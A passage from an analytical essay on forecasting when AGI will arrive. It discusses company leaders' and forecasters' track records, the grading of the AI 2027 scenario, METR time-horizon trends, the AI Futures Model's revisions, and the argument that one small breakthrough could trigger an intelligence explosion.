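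A company's purchases are a useful check on what its leaders say, because buying too much or too little costs real money. In the early 2026 interview, Amodei explained why Anthropic had not ordered as much computing power as it could. Its revenue was about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. But a company has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. If Anthropic committed to spending $1 trillion a year on computing and revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

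Patel objected that someone who truly expected a country of geniuses within three years would want the biggest data centre possible. This caution seemed to him more like that of someone expecting to wait ten years. Amodei replied that he was mostly uncertain about revenue, which might follow the technology by one to five years. He added that the industry as a whole was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026, and that roughly tripling this each year would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year.

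Amodei's reply is coherent, but it means Anthropic's purchases are weak evidence for his date. A company that expected AGI in two years and slow adoption might order about as much as one that expected AGI in six years and fast adoption. The purchases do show that he is not certain enough of the date to stake the company on it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Early forecasts of human-level AI were much too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Many forecasters put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like older predictions that had already failed.

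Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected, including his own forecasts for the LEAP panel. One of his measures is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes at a given success rate.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030; most others lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
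| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026; average well below | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
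| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reckons that listeners should have expected anything the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

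Todd gives two reasons for his own errors, and they probably apply to other forecasters too. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that the future pace would fall halfway between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued. He also misread low test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the rise to 4% and expects two more points at each step will be far too low within a couple of steps.

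Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Forecasts made a year ahead by people who follow AI closely were also fairly good. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, reviewed a survey of predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the result 82%. The people in this survey expected the jump in FrontierMath scores, while most of the LEAP panel expected a lower score even a year later, so what Todd found may partly depend on who was asked.

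The pattern Todd describes goes back several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 resolved questions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to Gizmodo, experts in the tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025.

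Company leaders look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that grades prominent predictions. By September 2026 the site had settled five predictions, and only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Five is a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

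In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The site counts this as wrong, but the verdict depends on the exact claim. Amodei maintains that the prediction came true at Anthropic and at many of its customers, and he concedes that lines of code are a very weak measure of how much of an engineer's work AI can do. He seems to have been right about his own company and too early about everyone else. That is a natural mistake for an insider, and it could easily affect his AGI forecasts too.

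### Grading *AI 2027*

The most detailed test of a short timeline comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, with many dated figures, how AI could fully automate coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, compares the scenario with what had happened so far.

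They scored each numerical prediction by its pace. If the scenario predicted that AI would make a gain in eight months and it took twelve, the pace is 8/12, or about 67%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 65%. A preliminary update in July raised it to about 75%.

The predictions in *AI 2027* varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best result was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

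Progress in time horizons was at 66% of the pace on the original graph, but an error had made that graph's predicted curve too steep. Progress was at 104% of the pace on a central trajectory from the model behind the graph.

The most important shortfall for self-reinforcing progress was in uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's output. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally thought it was at the start of the year. This was mainly because they had overestimated uplift at the start of the year.

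At 65% of the predicted pace, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would take about 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 75%, they would take 44 months and arrive around the end of 2028. Both dates come only from rescaling the timeline, which assumes that the pace stays the same.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and their choices affect the result. They averaged within categories first, so that categories with many predictions would not dominate. If they had counted every prediction equally, the average in February would have been 75% and the median 84%. But they published all the individual grades, and their headline figure is the less flattering one. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It predicted faster progress than occurred, but most other forecasts were too slow by a larger margin.

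### From benchmark scores to a date for AGI

Someone who forecast the last 18 months well deserves only somewhat more trust about AGI, because the successes in Todd's table are not independent. The same models produced the mathematics scores, the programming scores and much of the revenue, so one correct guess, that the faster pace of 2024 would continue, was enough to get all of them right.

Benchmarks also measure the abilities that are easiest to test. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy analysed an earlier forecasting tournament on Metaculus and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computation and research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Rapid gains on benchmarks therefore do not mean that everything connected with AI is moving faster than forecast.

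This matters because AGI has to be good at nearly everything, so its date depends on whichever ability comes last. Suppose AI matches experts at mathematics in 2026, at programming in 2027 and at running a long scientific project in 2036. A forecaster who got the first two dates right and expected AGI in 2027 would be wrong by nine years. Amodei's and Hassabis's remaining doubts are about work like the scientific project, where nobody can quickly check the result. Amodei is almost certain that what models learn from checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks, and says it already does to a large extent. Hassabis expects the natural sciences to take longer, because testing a prediction about a new chemical compound may require a laboratory experiment.

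A rough calculation shows how much the recent results should change a forecast. Suppose someone gave AGI by 2030 a 20% chance in early 2025, and thinks progress as fast as that of the following 18 months had a 60% chance of happening if AGI was coming by 2030 and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The results double their odds from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%. That is a large change, but AGI by 2030 is still less likely than not. To reach 50%, they would have to think such fast progress was four times as likely if AGI was coming by 2030 as if it wasn't.

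The company leaders' record can also be used to correct their dates. Todd's rule of thumb multiplies their forecast times by one to three, which would turn "about three years" in late 2026 into a range from late 2029 to late 2035. The July pace of *AI 2027* would turn it into four years, or late 2030. Both corrections come from forecasts of events much nearer and better defined than AGI. The delay could be longer if AGI needs an ingredient that nobody has found, or there could be no delay if AI speeds up the research enough.

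## How do forecasters turn steady trends into a date?

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster picks a measure of AI progress, estimates how fast it has been growing, decides what level would count as the milestone, and extends the trend until it reaches that level. The arithmetic is easy, but the choice made at each step can move the date by several years.

### The case for steady scaling

The method only makes sense if progress continues at a fairly steady rate. The main reason to expect this is that AI has kept improving as developers have put more into it, and those inputs are fairly predictable a few years ahead.

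In March 2025 Todd argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises tasks and developers' software rewards its successes. The third is letting the model use more computation on each answer, and the fourth is "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a long task. All four have kept working so far. It was reasonable for Todd to extrapolate from these trends, but he set the rate of progress too low.

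The inputs cannot grow at their present rates forever, though. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance of a slowdown soon, as companies run up against limits on chip production, investment, energy and the supply of researchers. AI may also have limitations that more of the same inputs won't fix. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, doubts most such claims, because the last ten years have been "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He takes two seriously: AI still learns little after training ends, and it needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing.

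### What to measure

Revenue is the simplest measure. In December 2025 the leading AI companies were taking in about $20 billion a year, and that figure was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it reaches $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this method a little weight, since revenue trends change all the time and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

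An older approach is to estimate how much computation the human brain uses and predict when AI developers will have as much. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 moved his date to 2040. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to *train* something like a brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson, another researcher, added the effect of AI helping with AI research and got 2040. Computation and algorithms then improved faster than he assumed, and with the newer figures his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

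Most recent forecasts use test results instead, and above all METR's time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can check. The version it released in January 2026 has 228 tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks, it uses estimated times.

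Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. Both have grown at similar rates.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them much sooner. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human standard to a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project before. Someone who knows the code well would often be faster. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a manager could hand them out to a thousand people.

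The doubling time depends on which years the forecaster includes. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks:

| Period (up to late 2025) | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
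| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimated doubling time also depends on the set of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's old tasks, compared with 89 days with the new ones. By November 2026, the usual figure was about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

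Some of the growth may also come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. Growth didn't slow afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling about every 113 days.

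### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose the best AI had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, and the milestone is a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 2,000 / 3.1, or about 645, which takes log₂(645) ≈ 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach the milestone in about 37 months, in mid-2029.

The table repeats the calculation for other horizons and other doubling times.

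| Horizon required | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 5.5 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | Spring 2028 | About the end of 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | August 2030 | Late 2031 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | Early 2030 | Spring 2031 | Autumn 2032 |
| A hundred work-years (200,000 hours) | 16.0 | Autumn 2031 | Autumn 2033 | Autumn 2035 |

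The threshold affects the date about as much as the trend does. If the doubling time is four months, requiring a work-year instead of a work-month delays the date by 14 months. Keeping the work-year threshold and slowing the doubling time to 5.5 months delays it by another 14 months.

Forecasters can roughly estimate the doubling time from METR's measurements, but not the threshold, and it is unclear whether any finite horizon is the right one. Someone who chooses a work-month might argue that nearly all software projects break down into pieces of that size, which other AIs can check and combine. Someone who chooses three years might say that the hard part of a large project is noticing in the third year that a decision in the first was wrong. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether 100 years would be needed.

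Forecasters must also judge how far to extend the line. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. METR's long-run trend began in 2019, so by this rule it might hold until about 2033. The faster trend is about three years old, so the rule would extend it to late 2029, just past the work-year date in the table.

### A test that the models have nearly outgrown

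METR can measure a model's horizon well only if its task suite has enough tasks that the model fails, and few such tasks are left. The January version of the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the newly released Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She concluded that her forecast was much too low, but she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

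Even a large error in the horizons can move a forecast date by only a few months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that is only 1.2 doublings, so the date would move by less than five months. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

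A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared how well AI did on OpenAI's and Google's internal research tasks, using the companies' own data, with the horizons that the same models' general benchmark scores would imply on METR's scale. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so switching from METR's tasks to OpenAI's would delay every date in the four-month column by about 20 months. The delay would be longer if horizons on real work also grow more slowly, as Naam found for OpenAI's tasks between June and October 2026.

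Other estimates of the gap are much smaller. Redwood Research estimated that time horizons at 50% success on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third of those on METR's tasks, and found no sign that the gap was growing quickly. It also found horizons about 20 times longer than METR's on tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check. Naam concedes that his conversion from benchmark scores may not be ideal, that some of the company tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be ahead of the other two. Even so, AI's time horizon clearly depends on the kind of task, and a forecaster who extends METR's line is assuming that the tasks that matter for the milestone resemble METR's.

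METR has tried to close this gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) test models on work that matters for AI research, and they add in the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new version of the tests has much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress was still exponential on tasks with checkable answers.

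### How the AI Futures Model works

A straight extrapolation leaves out three things that could bend the line. Inputs may grow more slowly, which would bend it downwards. AI may speed up AI research, which would bend it upwards. And if AI ever beats humans at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite. Steady doubling can never produce an infinite horizon, so each doubling would have to take less time than the last. The AI Futures Model is designed to include all three.

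The model tracks effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gain from better methods). It starts with projections of the leading company's chips and research staff. These determine how fast the company's methods improve, and so how fast effective compute grows. The forecaster then sets an "anchor", the amount of effective compute at which AI will count as an Automated Coder. In the original version, the anchor comes from METR's trend and a guess at the horizon required.

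Better AI speeds up AI research. It writes code faster, so researchers can run their experiments sooner. Later it also acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Methods then improve faster, which raises effective compute and produces still better AI. Limited computing power for experiments and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas slow this loop. A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when the AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher.

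Many of the settings are guesses, so forecasters run the model many times with different values and use the spread of results as the forecast. Each forecaster uses their own settings, then adjusts the result for whatever they think the model has missed.

The shape of the time-horizon curve is one of the most important settings. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, the horizon reaches a work-year in mid-2028, a year earlier than with steady four-month doublings, and becomes infinite in September 2029. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, replacing such a curve with a steady exponential delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. A steady exponential with a four-month doubling time gave 2030.

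The argument for shorter doublings is mostly theoretical. METR compared several curves with its data up to March 2025, and a steady exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time.

The model's dates don't seem to depend on its complexity. METR built a much simpler version, which predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, and concluded that the original's results were fairly robust. The simpler version still had the two largest uncertainties: how to measure the gain from better methods, and how much real work AI can automate at a given level of effective compute.

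### Five forecasts in twenty months

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates repeatedly since publishing its scenario *AI 2027*. The table shows medians where the project gave them. Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead forecast with Kokotajlo.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full automation of coding | 2027 in the scenario; 2030 for Lifland |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 for Kokotajlo; early 2032 for Lifland |
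| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo; mid-2030 for Lifland |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 for Kokotajlo; January 2029 for Halstead; January 2030 for Lifland |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 for all the forecasters |

Most of the delay in the December 2025 forecast came from corrections to the model, not from news about AI. With Lifland's settings, the new model put full coding automation five years later than the old one did. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The old model did not account for improvements getting harder to find, and it had a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added about a year, including the computation needed to run experiments added another, and smaller changes added the fifth.

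In April the dates moved earlier again, reversing most of the previous shift. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR's data supported the shorter doubling time, but the lower threshold rested on his judgement. In the simple table above, lowering the threshold brings the date forward by about six months.

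In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August that their dates had become only slightly earlier, although Kokotajlo's had moved by about seven months. Their method changed more. They were unhappy with time horizons for the reasons given above, so they added two other anchors, revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a software engineer).

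A simplified version of the uplift method extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast in August 2026, an uplift of 2, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the method tracks uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings of five months each, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The result is sensitive to the starting estimate. If the uplift in August was only 1.2, the date is May 2029, and if it was 4, the date is September 2027.

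The three anchors gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because all three anchors are based on the same few models.

### The November update

The November revision was a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attributed a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI itself. They then used six methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

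| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on an index of general AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, which assumes that AI can keep speeding up its own progress through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
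| The AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because that condition rules out many of the fastest-growing runs.

The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Such an AI would be much closer to AGI than one that only does AI research. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

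The six results are less independent than they look, because most of them use figures from inside one company. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that Anthropic has probably also increased its computation for experiments faster than before, so AI may account for less of the speedup. Tadepalli also notes that METR's findings cover only AI research. People with long timelines often expect the delay to come later, when AI has to master fields where data is slow to collect, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

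The forecasters accept that their model went wrong. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. They considered whether the model's settings or structure were wrong, but reached no strong conclusions. One of their simple methods implies that uplift has recently been rising by a larger factor with each further gain in ability. If so, the December 2025 correction, which cut the benefit of AI that can do only part of the work, probably went too far. There were still good reasons for the correction, because improvements do get harder to find.

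Between December and August, Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder earlier by two years, and the November update moved a harder milestone into 2027 as well. After moving this far in a year, these dates could easily move again, in either direction.

### What a trend assumes about new ideas

METR's trend line since 2019 reflects every new method that has gone into the models. A forecaster who extends it therefore assumes that useful new ideas will keep arriving at about the same rate, with about the same total effect.

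Gains from better methods work the same way. Suppose these methods give a threefold gain each year, made up of ten separate improvements of about 12% each (1.12^10 is about 3). If a researcher announces a new training method that gives a 12% gain, the forecast shouldn't change, because the trend already includes ten such improvements a year. A single method that gave a threefold gain would add an extra year of progress, but only if the usual ten improvements arrived as well.

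Past progress in AI also depended on new ideas, so the trend already includes their effect. The common objection that trends can't predict AGI because it needs new ideas therefore only works if the missing idea is harder to find than earlier ones. Likewise, someone who takes a date from the trend and then moves it earlier because "there might also be a breakthrough" has counted the ordinary breakthroughs twice.

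Reinforcement learning shows how hard it is to say what counts as ordinary progress. Companies began to scale it up heavily in 2024, and the time horizons on METR's graph began to double faster at about the same time. ryan_greenblatt had thought the scale-up might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but found progress only somewhat faster than before. This major change in training therefore appears on the graph mainly as a steeper slope, without a sudden jump.

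Forecasters who use the trend since 2019 treat that change as one of several over a long period, while those who use only the trend since 2024 assume that its effect will last or that something equally good will replace it. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that the effect would not last, because companies cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace once it takes up most of their training computation. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts the same slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but still takes the current rate as a sign that AGI is about three years away. As of November 2026, the slowdown had not happened.

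Kokotajlo has also wondered whether to give each year some chance of a new method that changes the slope of the trend, instead of extending a single line. If reinforcement learning is the only such method since 2019, these changes happen about once every seven years, and the chance of another within three years is a little over a third. That estimate is very weak because it rests on one case.

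## What is the argument that one small breakthrough could be enough?

A trend in AI progress already allows for useful ideas arriving at their usual rate. The breakthrough argument concerns an exceptional idea, small in itself, that would take AI from well short of AGI to well past it. People who make the argument rarely set it out in steps, but most versions rest on some or all of four premises:

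1. Current AI lacks something specific that general intelligence needs.
2. The missing piece is simple to supply once someone finds it.
3. The computation to exploit it already exists.
4. The resulting AI can improve AI itself.

If a simple piece is missing and the hardware to run it already exists, finding that piece would cause a jump in AI ability. The new AI would then do AI research, which would speed up further progress.

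The argument as a whole can be unlikely even if each premise is more likely than not. If each of the four premises has a 60% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. But some versions of the argument need fewer premises, depending on what "small" means.

### Three meanings of "small"

A breakthrough can be small because it is short to describe, because it takes few resources to build, or because it is a slight gain that crosses a threshold. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, shows the difference. The idea behind it is simply that a splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. But building the reactor took hundreds of tonnes of graphite and tens of tonnes of uranium. The final step was slight, since the reaction could sustain itself once the team added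 a 57th layer to the 56 already in place.

| Meaning of "small" | Something specific is missing | Simple once found | Computation already exists | The AI can improve AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short to describe | Needed | Needed | Needed for a quick effect | Needed only for self-reinforcing progress |
| Cheap to build | Needed | Needed | Needed, and within a small group's reach | Needed only for self-reinforcing progress |
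| A slight gain that crosses a threshold | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for the AI's own research | Needed |

If AI research by AI were already just short of sustaining itself, an ordinary 5% improvement to today's training methods could be enough to make it self-sustaining. The other two versions need a real discovery, and even an idea that can be stated briefly can be very hard to find or very expensive to use.

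### Chain reactions

The oldest version of the argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes this passage.

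Good's argument uses only the premise that AI can improve AI. It starts once the machine exists, so it doesn't address whether a small discovery or decades of steady work produced it. Good also goes too far in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If a machine is 10% better at design than the one before, but the next improvement is 20% harder to find, progress slows down.

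Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, added the comparison with Fermi's reactor in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). The reaction depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each splitting atom that go on to split another. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place and the control rods far enough out, k reached 1.0006. The intensity doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes.

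Suppose a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and goes through 10,000 rounds of splitting. If k is 0.9994, two or three neutrons are left. If k is 1.0006, there are about 400,000. A difference in k of about a tenth of a percent separates a reaction that dies out from one that keeps growing. Yudkowsky argues that small, steady additions to a system can suddenly have an enormous effect when the system's output feeds back into its input.

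He calls the analogy inexact. A reactor repeats the same reaction, while an AI has to find a new improvement each time, so its equivalent of k would change as it went along. If improvements became harder to find, k could start above 1 and later drop below it, which a later section treats mathematically.

A reader made a stronger objection in the comments, which is that Fermi knew in advance which layer would matter because he had a precise theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The story is good evidence that such thresholds exist, but no evidence that AI is near one.

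Even Fermi's theory might have left something out. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a later retelling on the website for Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Fermi avoided many complications by running the reactor at low intensity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb was inert. Someone who had correctly located the threshold for AI could likewise be wrong about how fast progress would be beyond it.

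In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses an example from nuclear physics to argue that an expert's confidence that something is far off can be very weak evidence that it is. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech the next day and within hours thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons.

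This is a fair warning against ruling out early dates, but it gives less support to the idea that one insight is enough. Szilard's idea had no practical use until chemists discovered, at the end of 1938, that uranium atoms split, and a working reactor came nine years after his idea. Rutherford's remark is also famous because it was wrong, while people who doubted that cheap fusion power was near have so far been right. Russell thought that AGI would need several conceptual breakthroughs.

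### Is something specific missing?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues still described a "relatively broad consensus" that today's methods are insufficient.

This supports the premise that something is missing, but not that it is a single or simple thing. A researcher could have agreed with the majority whether they thought AI lacked one clever algorithm or a dozen difficult ones.

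Progress since the survey has been much faster than most forecasters expected, which counts against the view that current approaches were nearly exhausted. But much of it came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer, which companies had only recently begun to scale up when AAAI published its results. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training now often take as much computation as the initial training on text, or more. Respondents who took "current approaches" to mean only that initial training could reasonably claim to have been right, while those who meant deep learning as a whole have more reason to reconsider.

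Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known recent case that current AI is missing something. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) describes an interview with Patel in which Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said that AI was returning to an "age of research". His main evidence is how little data people need. A teenager learns to drive with about ten hours of practice, while AI needs far more. He thinks this points to a specific principle of machine learning, which he declined to describe. He expected AI to learn as well as a person in five to twenty years.

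Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. His view is therefore compatible with everything AI has achieved since, which makes it hard to test, especially while the principle is secret. The example of a teenager learning to drive is weaker than it sounds, because the teenager has already spent some sixteen years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do.

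John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, thought in early 2023 that AI was about half a dozen insights short of matching biological minds. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he listed memory, goals and planning among the things it lacked. By that estimate, one small breakthrough would be enough only after researchers had found the other five or so.

Enough people have named a missing piece for a rough check on what has happened to their candidates.

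| Candidate | Who named it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Russell, 2019 | Mostly there, in language models |
| Goals and planning | Carmack, 2023 | Mostly there for software, where agents finish tasks that take people hours or days |
| Long-term memory | Carmack, 2023; Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Partly there, since models can search stored notes and documents |
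| Forming new hypotheses | Hassabis, 2026 | Partly there. AI proves open conjectures, but there is little evidence that it asks important new questions |
| Reliable decisions in changing environments | Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Still weak |
| Continual learning | Legg, 2025; Kokotajlo; Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Missing in the strict sense, since a model's parameters stay fixed after training |
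| Learning from few examples | Sutskever, 2025; Kokotajlo | Still far behind people |

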